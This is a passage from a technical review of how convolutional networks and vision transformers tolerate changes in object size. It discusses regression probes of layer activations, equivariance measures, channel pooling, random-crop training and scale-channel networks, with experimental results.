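- Stretch: make the image as different as possible from the reference, either in its pixels or in the activations of an earlier layer.
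- Squeeze: keep the unit's response as close as possible to its response to the reference.

An image-generating network turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. In each of up to 500 rounds, the program produces 50 pictures, ranks them on both goals and uses the best to choose the next 50. The program needs only the unit's responses, not gradients, so experimenters could in principle use it on brain cells.

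Tausani and colleagues tested 77 output units of a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. The new images lay at an average distance of 271 from the references, out of a possible 388 for images of that size. The units' responses fell by 34 per cent on average. Rotating, shifting or scaling the reference produced images closer to it, yet the most extreme of these changes reduced the response considerably more. Tausani and colleagues conclude that output units are not necessarily very tolerant of these standard transformations, but tolerate large changes of other kinds.

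The kind of change depended on where they applied the stretch. Stretching the pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast, with some changes in size. Stretching a middle layer mainly changed texture and colour, and stretching a late layer mainly changed the object's pose or the number of objects. A test that only resizes images therefore covers a small part of the changes a unit tolerates.

The comparison with resizing is not entirely fair, because the search selects images that keep the response high, while resizing is a fixed operation. Changes in size also produce relatively small pixel distances. If a black cylinder on a white background is 150 pixels long and grows from 20 to 40 pixels thick, the distance is about 95. Changing the brightness of the whole picture by half its range gives a distance of 194. The search could therefore favour brightness over size even for a unit that tolerates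 both equally well.

The name "scale invariant" may not fit Longon's channels. If channel 178 responds equally to thin cylinders, thick cylinders and many textures without any cylinder, its response to cylinders is steady across sizes only because it is loosely tuned in general. Researchers could test this by resizing the cylinder and also changing its texture, contrast and shape, choosing changes that alter an earlier layer's activations by the same amount. The name would be justified if Post's response changed much less with size than with the other changes.

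Tausani and colleagues also applied their method to 50 units in each of two hidden layers of ResNet-50. In the resulting images, one small region often stayed the same while the rest changed, which helped to identify the feature the unit responded to. The same search on channel 178 could start from a thin cylinder and stretch the activations of an earlier block, so that brightness would have less influence. If the cylinder's thickness varied freely among the resulting images, that would be strong evidence of tolerance to size, and it would not depend on any assumption about what In and Pre contribute.

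## Measurements on whole layers and on classification accuracy

A network can have size-tolerant channels without being a size-tolerant classifier, or the reverse. Measurements on single units therefore don't show how well the whole network tolerates changes in size or where that tolerance comes from.

In an early experiment, reported in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) gradually rescaled five photographs and measured how far the network's activations moved from those for the originals. Even slight rescaling changed the first layer's activations greatly, but it had less effect near the output, and the network's answers were fairly stable. Tolerance to rescaling must therefore develop between the first layer and the output.

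### Predicting an object's size from a layer

If a layer were fully invariant to size, its activations would contain no information about how large an object is. Graziani, Lompech and colleagues (2021), in *On the Scale Invariance in State of the Art CNNs*, tested this on two ImageNet classifiers, InceptionV3 and ResNet50. They used photographs with a single object and a hand-drawn box around it, and defined the object's scale as the area of the box divided by the area of the photograph. They averaged each feature map to one number, φᵢ, and looked for weights vᵢ that predict the scale:

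predicted scale = v₀ + Σᵢ vᵢ φᵢ.

They fitted the weights on 70 per cent of the photographs and tested them on the rest. The measure of success is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. It is negative for anything worse. These are the results for InceptionV3 on 441 photographs of albatrosses:

| Layer, from early to late | R², trained network | R², random weights |
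|---|---|---|
| mixed0 | −0.72 | −283 |
| mixed2 | −3.12 | −14.4 |
| mixed3 | 0.59 | −0.47 |
| mixed6 | 0.79 | −0.54 |
| mixed8 | 0.84 | −0.06 |
| mixed10 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| Category scores | −0.12 | −0.13 |
| Category probabilities | −3,861 | −0.13 |

Photographs of kites (the birds) and racing cars gave similar results, as did ResNet50. Most of the trained network is therefore far from invariant. Size becomes easier to predict up to mixed8, and Graziani and colleagues conclude that the network becomes invariant only at the very end. The category scores are weighted sums of the averaged maps from mixed10, so the invariance seems to come largely from final weights that cancel differences in size.

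However, a negative R² is weak evidence of invariance. The R² for mixed2 is −3.12, although that layer is clearly not invariant. Its units have small receptive fields, and a weighted sum of their averages doesn't indicate the size of a whole bird. The category scores might also contain size information that a linear formula can't extract. The extreme value for the probabilities probably reflects an unstable fit, since the regression had 1,000 inputs and only about 309 training photographs.

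The positive values also call for some caution, because the photographs differed in more than size. A close-up of an albatross may show individual feathers against a blurred background, and the regression could have used those details to predict the size.

### Image size and object scale

Graziani and colleagues collected pictures of birds of different sizes rather than resizing one photograph, because a network's activations also depend on the size of the input image. They demonstrated this effect with white noise, which contains no objects. A regression fitted to five noise images predicted the width of 20 others almost perfectly from deep-layer activations.

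The information came from padding, the border of zeros that convolutional layers add around each map. Units near the border respond differently from the rest, and they make up a larger share of a small map than of a large one. When Graziani and colleagues averaged only the units whose receptive fields lay entirely inside the image, the prediction failed (R² below 0).

They also took photographs in which the object filled the frame and resized them to widths between 75 and 500 pixels. The average probability of the correct category was roughly constant only between 175 and 300 pixels, a range that includes InceptionV3's training size of 299. Experiments that feed a network smaller images therefore change the input size as well as the object's size. Longon's zoom avoids this problem by stretching every crop back to 224 pixels.

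### Removing the layers that discard size

Doctors may want to know the size of objects in medical images. Graziani and colleagues adapted InceptionV3 to estimate the average area of cell nuclei in breast tissue. When they removed the layers after mixed8, where object scale had been easiest to predict, the average error was 54.93 pixels of area, compared with 81.85 when they kept those layers. The difference was statistically significant over ten training runs with different starting weights.

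This supports the layer-by-layer results in a practical task with entirely different images. But the shorter InceptionV3 also has 51 per cent fewer parameters to train, which could explain part of the improvement by reducing overfitting, whether or not the removed layers discard information about size.

### How many feature maps it takes

A single channel that responded more strongly to larger objects could in principle explain these results. Andrearczyk, Graziani and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of Scale Equivariance in Internal Representations of CNNs*, checked whether one feature map is enough. They examined mixed8, which has 1,280 maps, and added a penalty on the size of the weights to the regression:

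error = Σⱼ (yⱼ − ŷⱼ)² + α Σᵢ |vᵢ|.

Here yⱼ is the true scale of the object in photograph j, and ŷⱼ is the predicted scale. This study used the square root of the area ratio as the scale. The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, so the regression uses few maps. With 40 maps it reached an R² of 0.839, against 0.874 with all 1,280. About 13 maps still gave an R² above 0.6, but a single map was not enough.

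The code for size is partly shared between categories. A regression fitted to albatrosses predicted the size of kites with an R² of 0.745 and the size of racing cars with an R² of 0.560. Without the penalty, the R² for cars was only 0.086, presumably because the regression had relied on details specific to albatrosses.

### Why size information and invariant channels can coexist

Object size is easy to predict from the late layers, but some channels there can still be scale invariant, as Longon found. There are three reasons why both can be true.

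The prediction needs only about 3 per cent of the maps, so the regression would work just as well even if the other 97 per cent were all invariant.

The second reason is that Longon measures the centre unit, while the regression uses the average over the whole map. Suppose that a channel in a 14-by-14 map responds at 5.0 wherever it detects a bird's plumage. A small bird activates 9 units and a large one activates 36. The centre unit's response is 5.0 in both cases, so it is perfectly invariant, but the average over the 196 units rises from 0.23 to 0.92. Andrearczyk and colleagues recognise this effect. They argue that it can't be the whole explanation, because different objects activate different channels, yet the regression partly transfers from birds to cars. However, a channel that responds to the background might also transfer, since any large object leaves less background visible.

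The third reason is that the scaled copies needed to build an invariant channel also encode size. Suppose one channel has a response of 6 to a thin cylinder and 0 to a thick one, and another channel has the reverse. Their sum is 6 for both cylinders, while their difference is 6 for the thin one and −6 for the thick one. A later layer can use the sum to recognise a cylinder, and a regression can use the difference to measure its thickness. A layer with such copies would therefore contain size information whether or not the network combines them into an invariant channel.

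### A general measure of invariance

Regression shows whether size information is present, but not how much the activations change. Kvinge and colleagues developed a measure of that change, which they call the empirical equivariance deviation:

E(f, G) = (1 / |D||G|) Σₓ Σ_g m(f(gx), g f̂(x)).

D is a set of images, G is a set of transformations, and m is a distance between two responses. When the measure tests for invariance, f̂(x) is the mean response to all transformed versions of image x, and the g in front of it has no effect. The score is the average distance between each response and that mean, so a perfectly invariant network scores 0.

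For activations just before the final classification layer, Kvinge and colleagues also divide the score by M, the average distance between the activations for different images. Like the score of Goodfellow and colleagues, this penalises insensitivity, as two invented units and a left-right flip show:

| Unit | Original | Flipped | Distance from mean | M | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 5.00 | 5.20 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.05 |
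| Barely reacting | 4.00 | 4.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

After the division, the second unit scores ten times worse than the first, because flipping an image changes the unit's response about as much as replacing the image does. Without the division, the second unit would appear ten times as invariant as the first.

The same problem appeared in real networks. Kvinge and colleagues compared convolutional networks trained on rotated handwritten digits with networks that had random weights. When the score was computed from the category probabilities, which does not involve such a division, the random networks scored as the most invariant of all, above even networks with rotation built into their design. When it was computed just before the final layer, where the division is included, the random networks were clearly less invariant than the trained ones. The random networks probably scored so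 high on the first measure because an untrained network gives nearly the same probabilities for every image. Any claim that a trained layer is invariant to size should therefore include a comparison with an untrained network.

Kvinge and colleagues note that the measure doesn't cover scaling, because scaling has no exact inverse. Their main experiments use rotations of 45 degrees, so the findings apply to changes in size only by analogy.

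### Whether training produces equivariant layers

By analogy, one finding from Kvinge and colleagues seems to count against scaled copies. If a network builds invariance by combining copies, its earlier layers should be equivariant. They trained ten ordinary networks on randomly rotated digits and measured whether rotating a digit rotated each channel's map by the same amount. This equivariance changed slightly at the start of training and then did not improve in any layer, although the networks' final stages became more invariant. Kvinge and colleagues conclude that training on transformed images does not tend to produce invariance through equivariant layers.

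The conclusion fits the regression results well, since both place most of the invariance near the output. But the measurement compares each channel only with itself. Suppose channel 1 detects horizontal lines and channel 2 detects vertical ones. Rotating the image by 90 degrees moves the activity from channel 1 to channel 2, as it should if the channels are rotated copies of each other. The measure would count this as a failure, because neither channel's new map is a rotated version of its old one.

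In an appendix to the same paper, Kvinge and colleagues acknowledge that they would probably miss such copies and describe a preliminary search for them. They took small slices of the filters in AlexNet, rotated them by multiples of 90 degrees and looked for the closest match among the other filters in the same layer. In a network with rotation built in, the distance to the closest match was zero. In ordinary networks it was well above zero, and training on rotated digits did not reduce it. They consider learned copies unlikely in this example but do not rule them out.

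This is weak evidence about scaled copies. Learned copies are approximate, so the distance would never reach zero. A filter also takes input from many channels, and if those inputs are rotated copies of one another, the matching weights lie in different slices. Scaled copies also usually lie in different layers, which the search did not cover. Olah and colleagues found families of rotated copies in InceptionV1, so rotated copies can arise in a network trained on photographs, even if they did not arise here. Kvinge and colleagues do show that a network can become tolerant to a transformation without each channel becoming equivariant on its own.

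### Pooling over positions and over channels

Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training*, looked more directly at how networks combine copies. They distinguish two operations:

- Spatial pooling averages a channel's responses at neighbouring positions, which makes the result less sensitive to small shifts. A convolution does this if all the weights in its filter are about equal.
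- Channel pooling combines channels whose filters are transformed versions of one another, such as rotated or stretched copies. Adding a small and a large copy of one feature is an example.

Tomasini and colleagues separated the effects of channel pooling and spatial pooling by randomly rewiring the connections between the channels of successive layers, leaving the individual filters unchanged. This destroys channel pooling but preserves spatial pooling. They then distorted images smoothly, as if printed on a rubber sheet, and compared the change in each layer's activations with the change caused by random noise of the same strength.

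The rewiring should make no difference if the networks used only spatial pooling, and should remove any gain in tolerance from layer to layer if they used only channel pooling. The results for VGG networks lay between these extremes on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so Tomasini and colleagues conclude that training produces both kinds of pooling. Changes in the filters are consistent with this conclusion. In VGG11 trained on CIFAR-10, the filters became smoother with training in layers 2 to 6 but not in layers 1, 7 and 8, where the rewiring had its largest effects.

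The finding makes Longon's hypothesis more plausible, because the hypothesis depends on the general operation of channel pooling, but it doesn't show that networks pool over size in particular. Rubber-sheet distortions include local stretching, shifts, rotations and shears, and the experiment doesn't separate them. Random rewiring also destroys features as well as undoing pooling. A channel that detected a dog's ear from several kinds of edge will detect nothing recognisable once its inputs come from the wrong channels. The loss of tolerance might be a side effect of losing these features.

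How much channel pooling matters also seems to depend on the task. Tomasini and colleagues trained the same kinds of network to judge whether two dots were closer together than a set distance. On this task, rewiring the channels made almost no difference, and the networks relied on spatial pooling.

### What random crops teach a network

A network may learn to tolerate changes in size from its training images. Standard ImageNet training uses random resized crops, which means cutting out a random part of each photograph and resizing it to 224 by 224 pixels. The crop covers between 8 and 100 per cent of the photograph's area, so an object's area can grow by a factor of up to 12.5 and its width by a factor of about 3.5.

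Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos, in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021), tested the assumption on ResNet-18. A random resized crop changes both the size and the position of an object, so they trained separate networks with each change alone and with both:

| Training images | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Fixed central crop (neither change) | 63.49% |
| Central crop of random size (size only) | 67.84% |
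| Random shift of up to 30% (position only) | 69.14% |
| Random shift, then central crop of random size | 69.30% |
| Standard random resized crop | 70.05% |

Random shifts alone gained 5.65 points, compared with 6.56 for the standard crops. Changing the size alone gained 4.35 points, but adding size changes to the shifts gained only another 0.16. Most of the benefit of random crops therefore comes from changes in position, even though convolution already treats all positions alike.

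These are accuracies on photographs at their normal size, so they don't show how well each network copes with resized objects. Bouchacourt and colleagues measured that separately. They compared the activations just before the final layer for a photograph and an enlarged copy:

invariance = (b − d) / b,

where d is the distance between the two sets of activations and b is the typical distance between those of two different photographs. The score is 1 if enlargement changes nothing, and 0 if the enlarged copy is as different as an unrelated photograph.

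Training made ResNet-18 more invariant to shifts. It did not change the average invariance to enlargement, though it made the scores less variable. Random crops barely raised that average either. Bouchacourt and colleagues argue that invariance in general comes mainly from the training photographs, not from random crops or the network's design, but they describe the role of scaling as obscure.

The regression results suggest why. Bouchacourt and colleagues measured activations just before the final layer, where InceptionV3 still retains a good deal of size information (R² of 0.54). If the final weights cancel much of that information, a score computed before they are applied will miss a large part of the network's tolerance.

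Another experiment shows a limit to that tolerance. It used the same range of crop sizes but changed how often each size occurred. In the most extreme version, the average crop covered about 16 per cent of the photograph, which enlarges objects to roughly 2.5 times their original width. Accuracy on normal photographs fell to 63.74 per cent, about the same as with no random crops. If ResNet-18 were fully invariant to size, training mostly on enlarged objects would do less harm. However, small crops often miss some or all of the object, which may account for some of the loss.

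### Networks with pooling over sizes built in

Scale-channel networks show what happens when the design itself guarantees that copies exist. Jansson and Lindeberg (2021), in *Scale-invariant scale-channel networks*, make several resized copies of an image and process each with the same small network. They call each of these parallel branches a "scale channel", but a branch is an entire network and not a single feature map. The result for a category is the highest score from any branch:

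Λ(f) = max over s of φ(f_s),

where f_s is the image resized by a factor s and φ is the shared network. In their main version, 17 branches cover a sixteenfold range of sizes, each about 1.19 times the last. As in HMAX, which pools inside the network instead of at its output, a change in an object's size moves the responses from one copy to the next. The highest score stays the same unless it moves off the end of the range. Averaging the scores works similarly.

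The tests used handwritten digits at sizes from one half to eight. Jansson and Lindeberg trained some networks on a single size (1, 2 or 4) and others on the whole range from 1 to 4. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with the single-size results averaged over the three training sizes:

| Network | Trained on one size, tested on 1–4 | Trained on 1–4, tested on 1–4 | Trained on 1–4, tested on 4–8 |
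|---|---|---|---|
| Branches, average score | 99.32 | 99.40 | 96.50 |
| Branches, highest score | 99.32 | 99.32 | 94.37 |
| Branches, sliding over the image | 97.60 | 98.82 | 79.40 |
| Branches, learned combination | 59.00 | 99.33 | 89.54 |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 61.67 | 99.09 | 73.98 |

When the ordinary network was trained on one size, its accuracy dropped sharply on digits more than about 1.4 times larger or smaller. Training it on sizes from 1 to 2 did not help it recognise digits of size 4. The networks that took the average or the highest score recognised all sizes from 1 to 4 almost equally well, whichever size they had trained on.

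The network in the fourth row also has identical branches, but a final layer learns how to combine their outputs. When trained on one size, it did slightly worse than an ordinary network, because the final layer didn't learn useful weights for the branches that detect digits at other sizes. To be scale-invariant, a network must therefore have scaled copies of a feature and also weight them equally, as the sum in a residual block does.

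The spacing of the copies also affects accuracy, which improved considerably when Jansson and Lindeberg reduced the step between neighbouring branches from a factor of 2 to 1.41, but very little when they reduced it further. By that standard, a single pair of copies that differ in size by a factor of 2 is coarsely spaced.

Digits on a plain background are much easier to classify than photographs, and digits larger than size 4 may extend beyond the frame. In a test on small photographs from CIFAR-10, the networks with branches still handled new sizes considerably better than an ordinary network.

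### How current classifiers cope with changed size

Kirupakaran (2026), in *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance*, tested 20 ImageNet classifiers, from ResNet-18 to recent convolutional networks and vision transformers. Kirupakaran shrank the input images step by step and recorded the smallest relative size at which each classifier kept a set fraction of its normal accuracy. A smaller size means greater tolerance to shrinking.

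More accurate classifiers tolerated more shrinking (a correlation of −0.890). The fitted line is

smallest size = 1.639 − 1.282 × accuracy,

which gives 0.74 for a classifier with 70 per cent accuracy, about the level of ResNet-18, and 0.61 for one with 80 per cent. Once accuracy was taken into account, the number of parameters added almost nothing to the prediction (p = 0.80), and the type of network did not add significantly to it either.

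This pattern doesn't require any special mechanism for size. An accurate classifier may simply be more confident about most photographs, so that it takes more damage of any kind to change its answers. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, found a similar pattern for other transformations. They measured how quickly a classifier's output starts to change when an image shifts, rotates or shears very slightly:

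error = average of ‖d f(gₜx)/dt‖² / (number of outputs), at t = 0,

where gₜ is the transformation and t is its strength. Across 410 classifiers, the more accurate ones had smaller errors, and vision transformers were often less sensitive to shifts than convolutional networks. Larger training sets and better training methods could reduce the error as much as changes to the design. In ResNet-50, Gruver and colleagues also traced the error to individual layers, and the breakdown for scaling was almost identical to the one for shifts. They blame aliasing, which can arise when a layer reduces its resolution or applies a function such as ReLU. Part of a network's sensitivity to size may therefore have nothing to do with missing copies.

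Kirupakaran also measured how stable each classifier's internal activations were as the images shrank. This stability showed almost no correlation with tolerance (−0.003). With only 20 classifiers, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.53 and 0.48, so a moderate link is still possible. The result is consistent with the evidence that activations inside a network can vary with size while the final answer stays the same.

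Shrinking an entire image shrinks the background too, but in real scenes a dog can move nearer or farther away while the trees behind it stay where they are. Rahman, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer*, therefore made a version of ImageNet in which only the object changes size. Swin, a widely used vision transformer, is much more accurate than ResNet-18, but it is not invariant to object size, because the probability it gave to the correct category was unstable across these sizes.

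To reduce the problem, Rahman and colleagues added a component that stretches some parts of a layer's activations and compresses others, so that objects of different sizes end up in a more standard form. In one dimension, it replaces f(x) with f(l⁻¹(x)), where l is a function whose slope at each point is the local change of size. Because l always increases, the change can be undone exactly. Real objects can move in front of one another, so this only approximates what happens in a scene. The component improved both accuracy and consistency across sizes in four vision transformers (ViT, DeiT, Swin and BEiT). This suggests that differences in object size still reduce the accuracy of such classifiers, although an added component with its own training could also help in other ways.

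### What accuracy can reveal about mechanism

Several different networks could recognise small and large dogs equally well. One might have channels that respond to a dog's head at any size. Another might have separate channels for small and large heads, all connected to the category "dog". A third might rely on the texture of fur, which can look similar over a range of distances. Only the first would contain the kind of channel that Longon describes, but accuracy at the two sizes would not distinguish it from the others.

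In the digit experiments, accuracy on familiar sizes could not show which network had pooling over sizes built in. After training on sizes 1 to 4, the ordinary network scored 99.09 per cent within that range, and the highest-scoring network, which had the pooling, scored 99.32 per cent. At sizes from 4 to 8, the gap grew from 0.23 to more than 20 percentage points.

A fall in accuracy is also hard to interpret. It shows that the output as a whole is not invariant, but some channels may still be invariant. The cause may be an unfamiliar image size or, as in Longon's ablation experiment, missing context.

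Accuracy reveals most about how a network tolerates changes in size when it is measured at sizes absent from training. Such sizes are hard to find for ImageNet classifiers, because random crops already enlarge objects so much. Researchers could instead withhold sizes for only some categories, for example by training ResNet-18 on photographs in which dogs appear at every size but cats are always small, and then testing it on large cats. If it recognised them nearly as well as large dogs, the tolerance must have come from features that the two categories share, such as channels for fur or ears that work at several sizes. If it failed, it had probably learned each category's sizes separately. Researchers could then remove the channels that pass Longon's criteria from the same networks and test whether this harms the recognition of large cats in particular.
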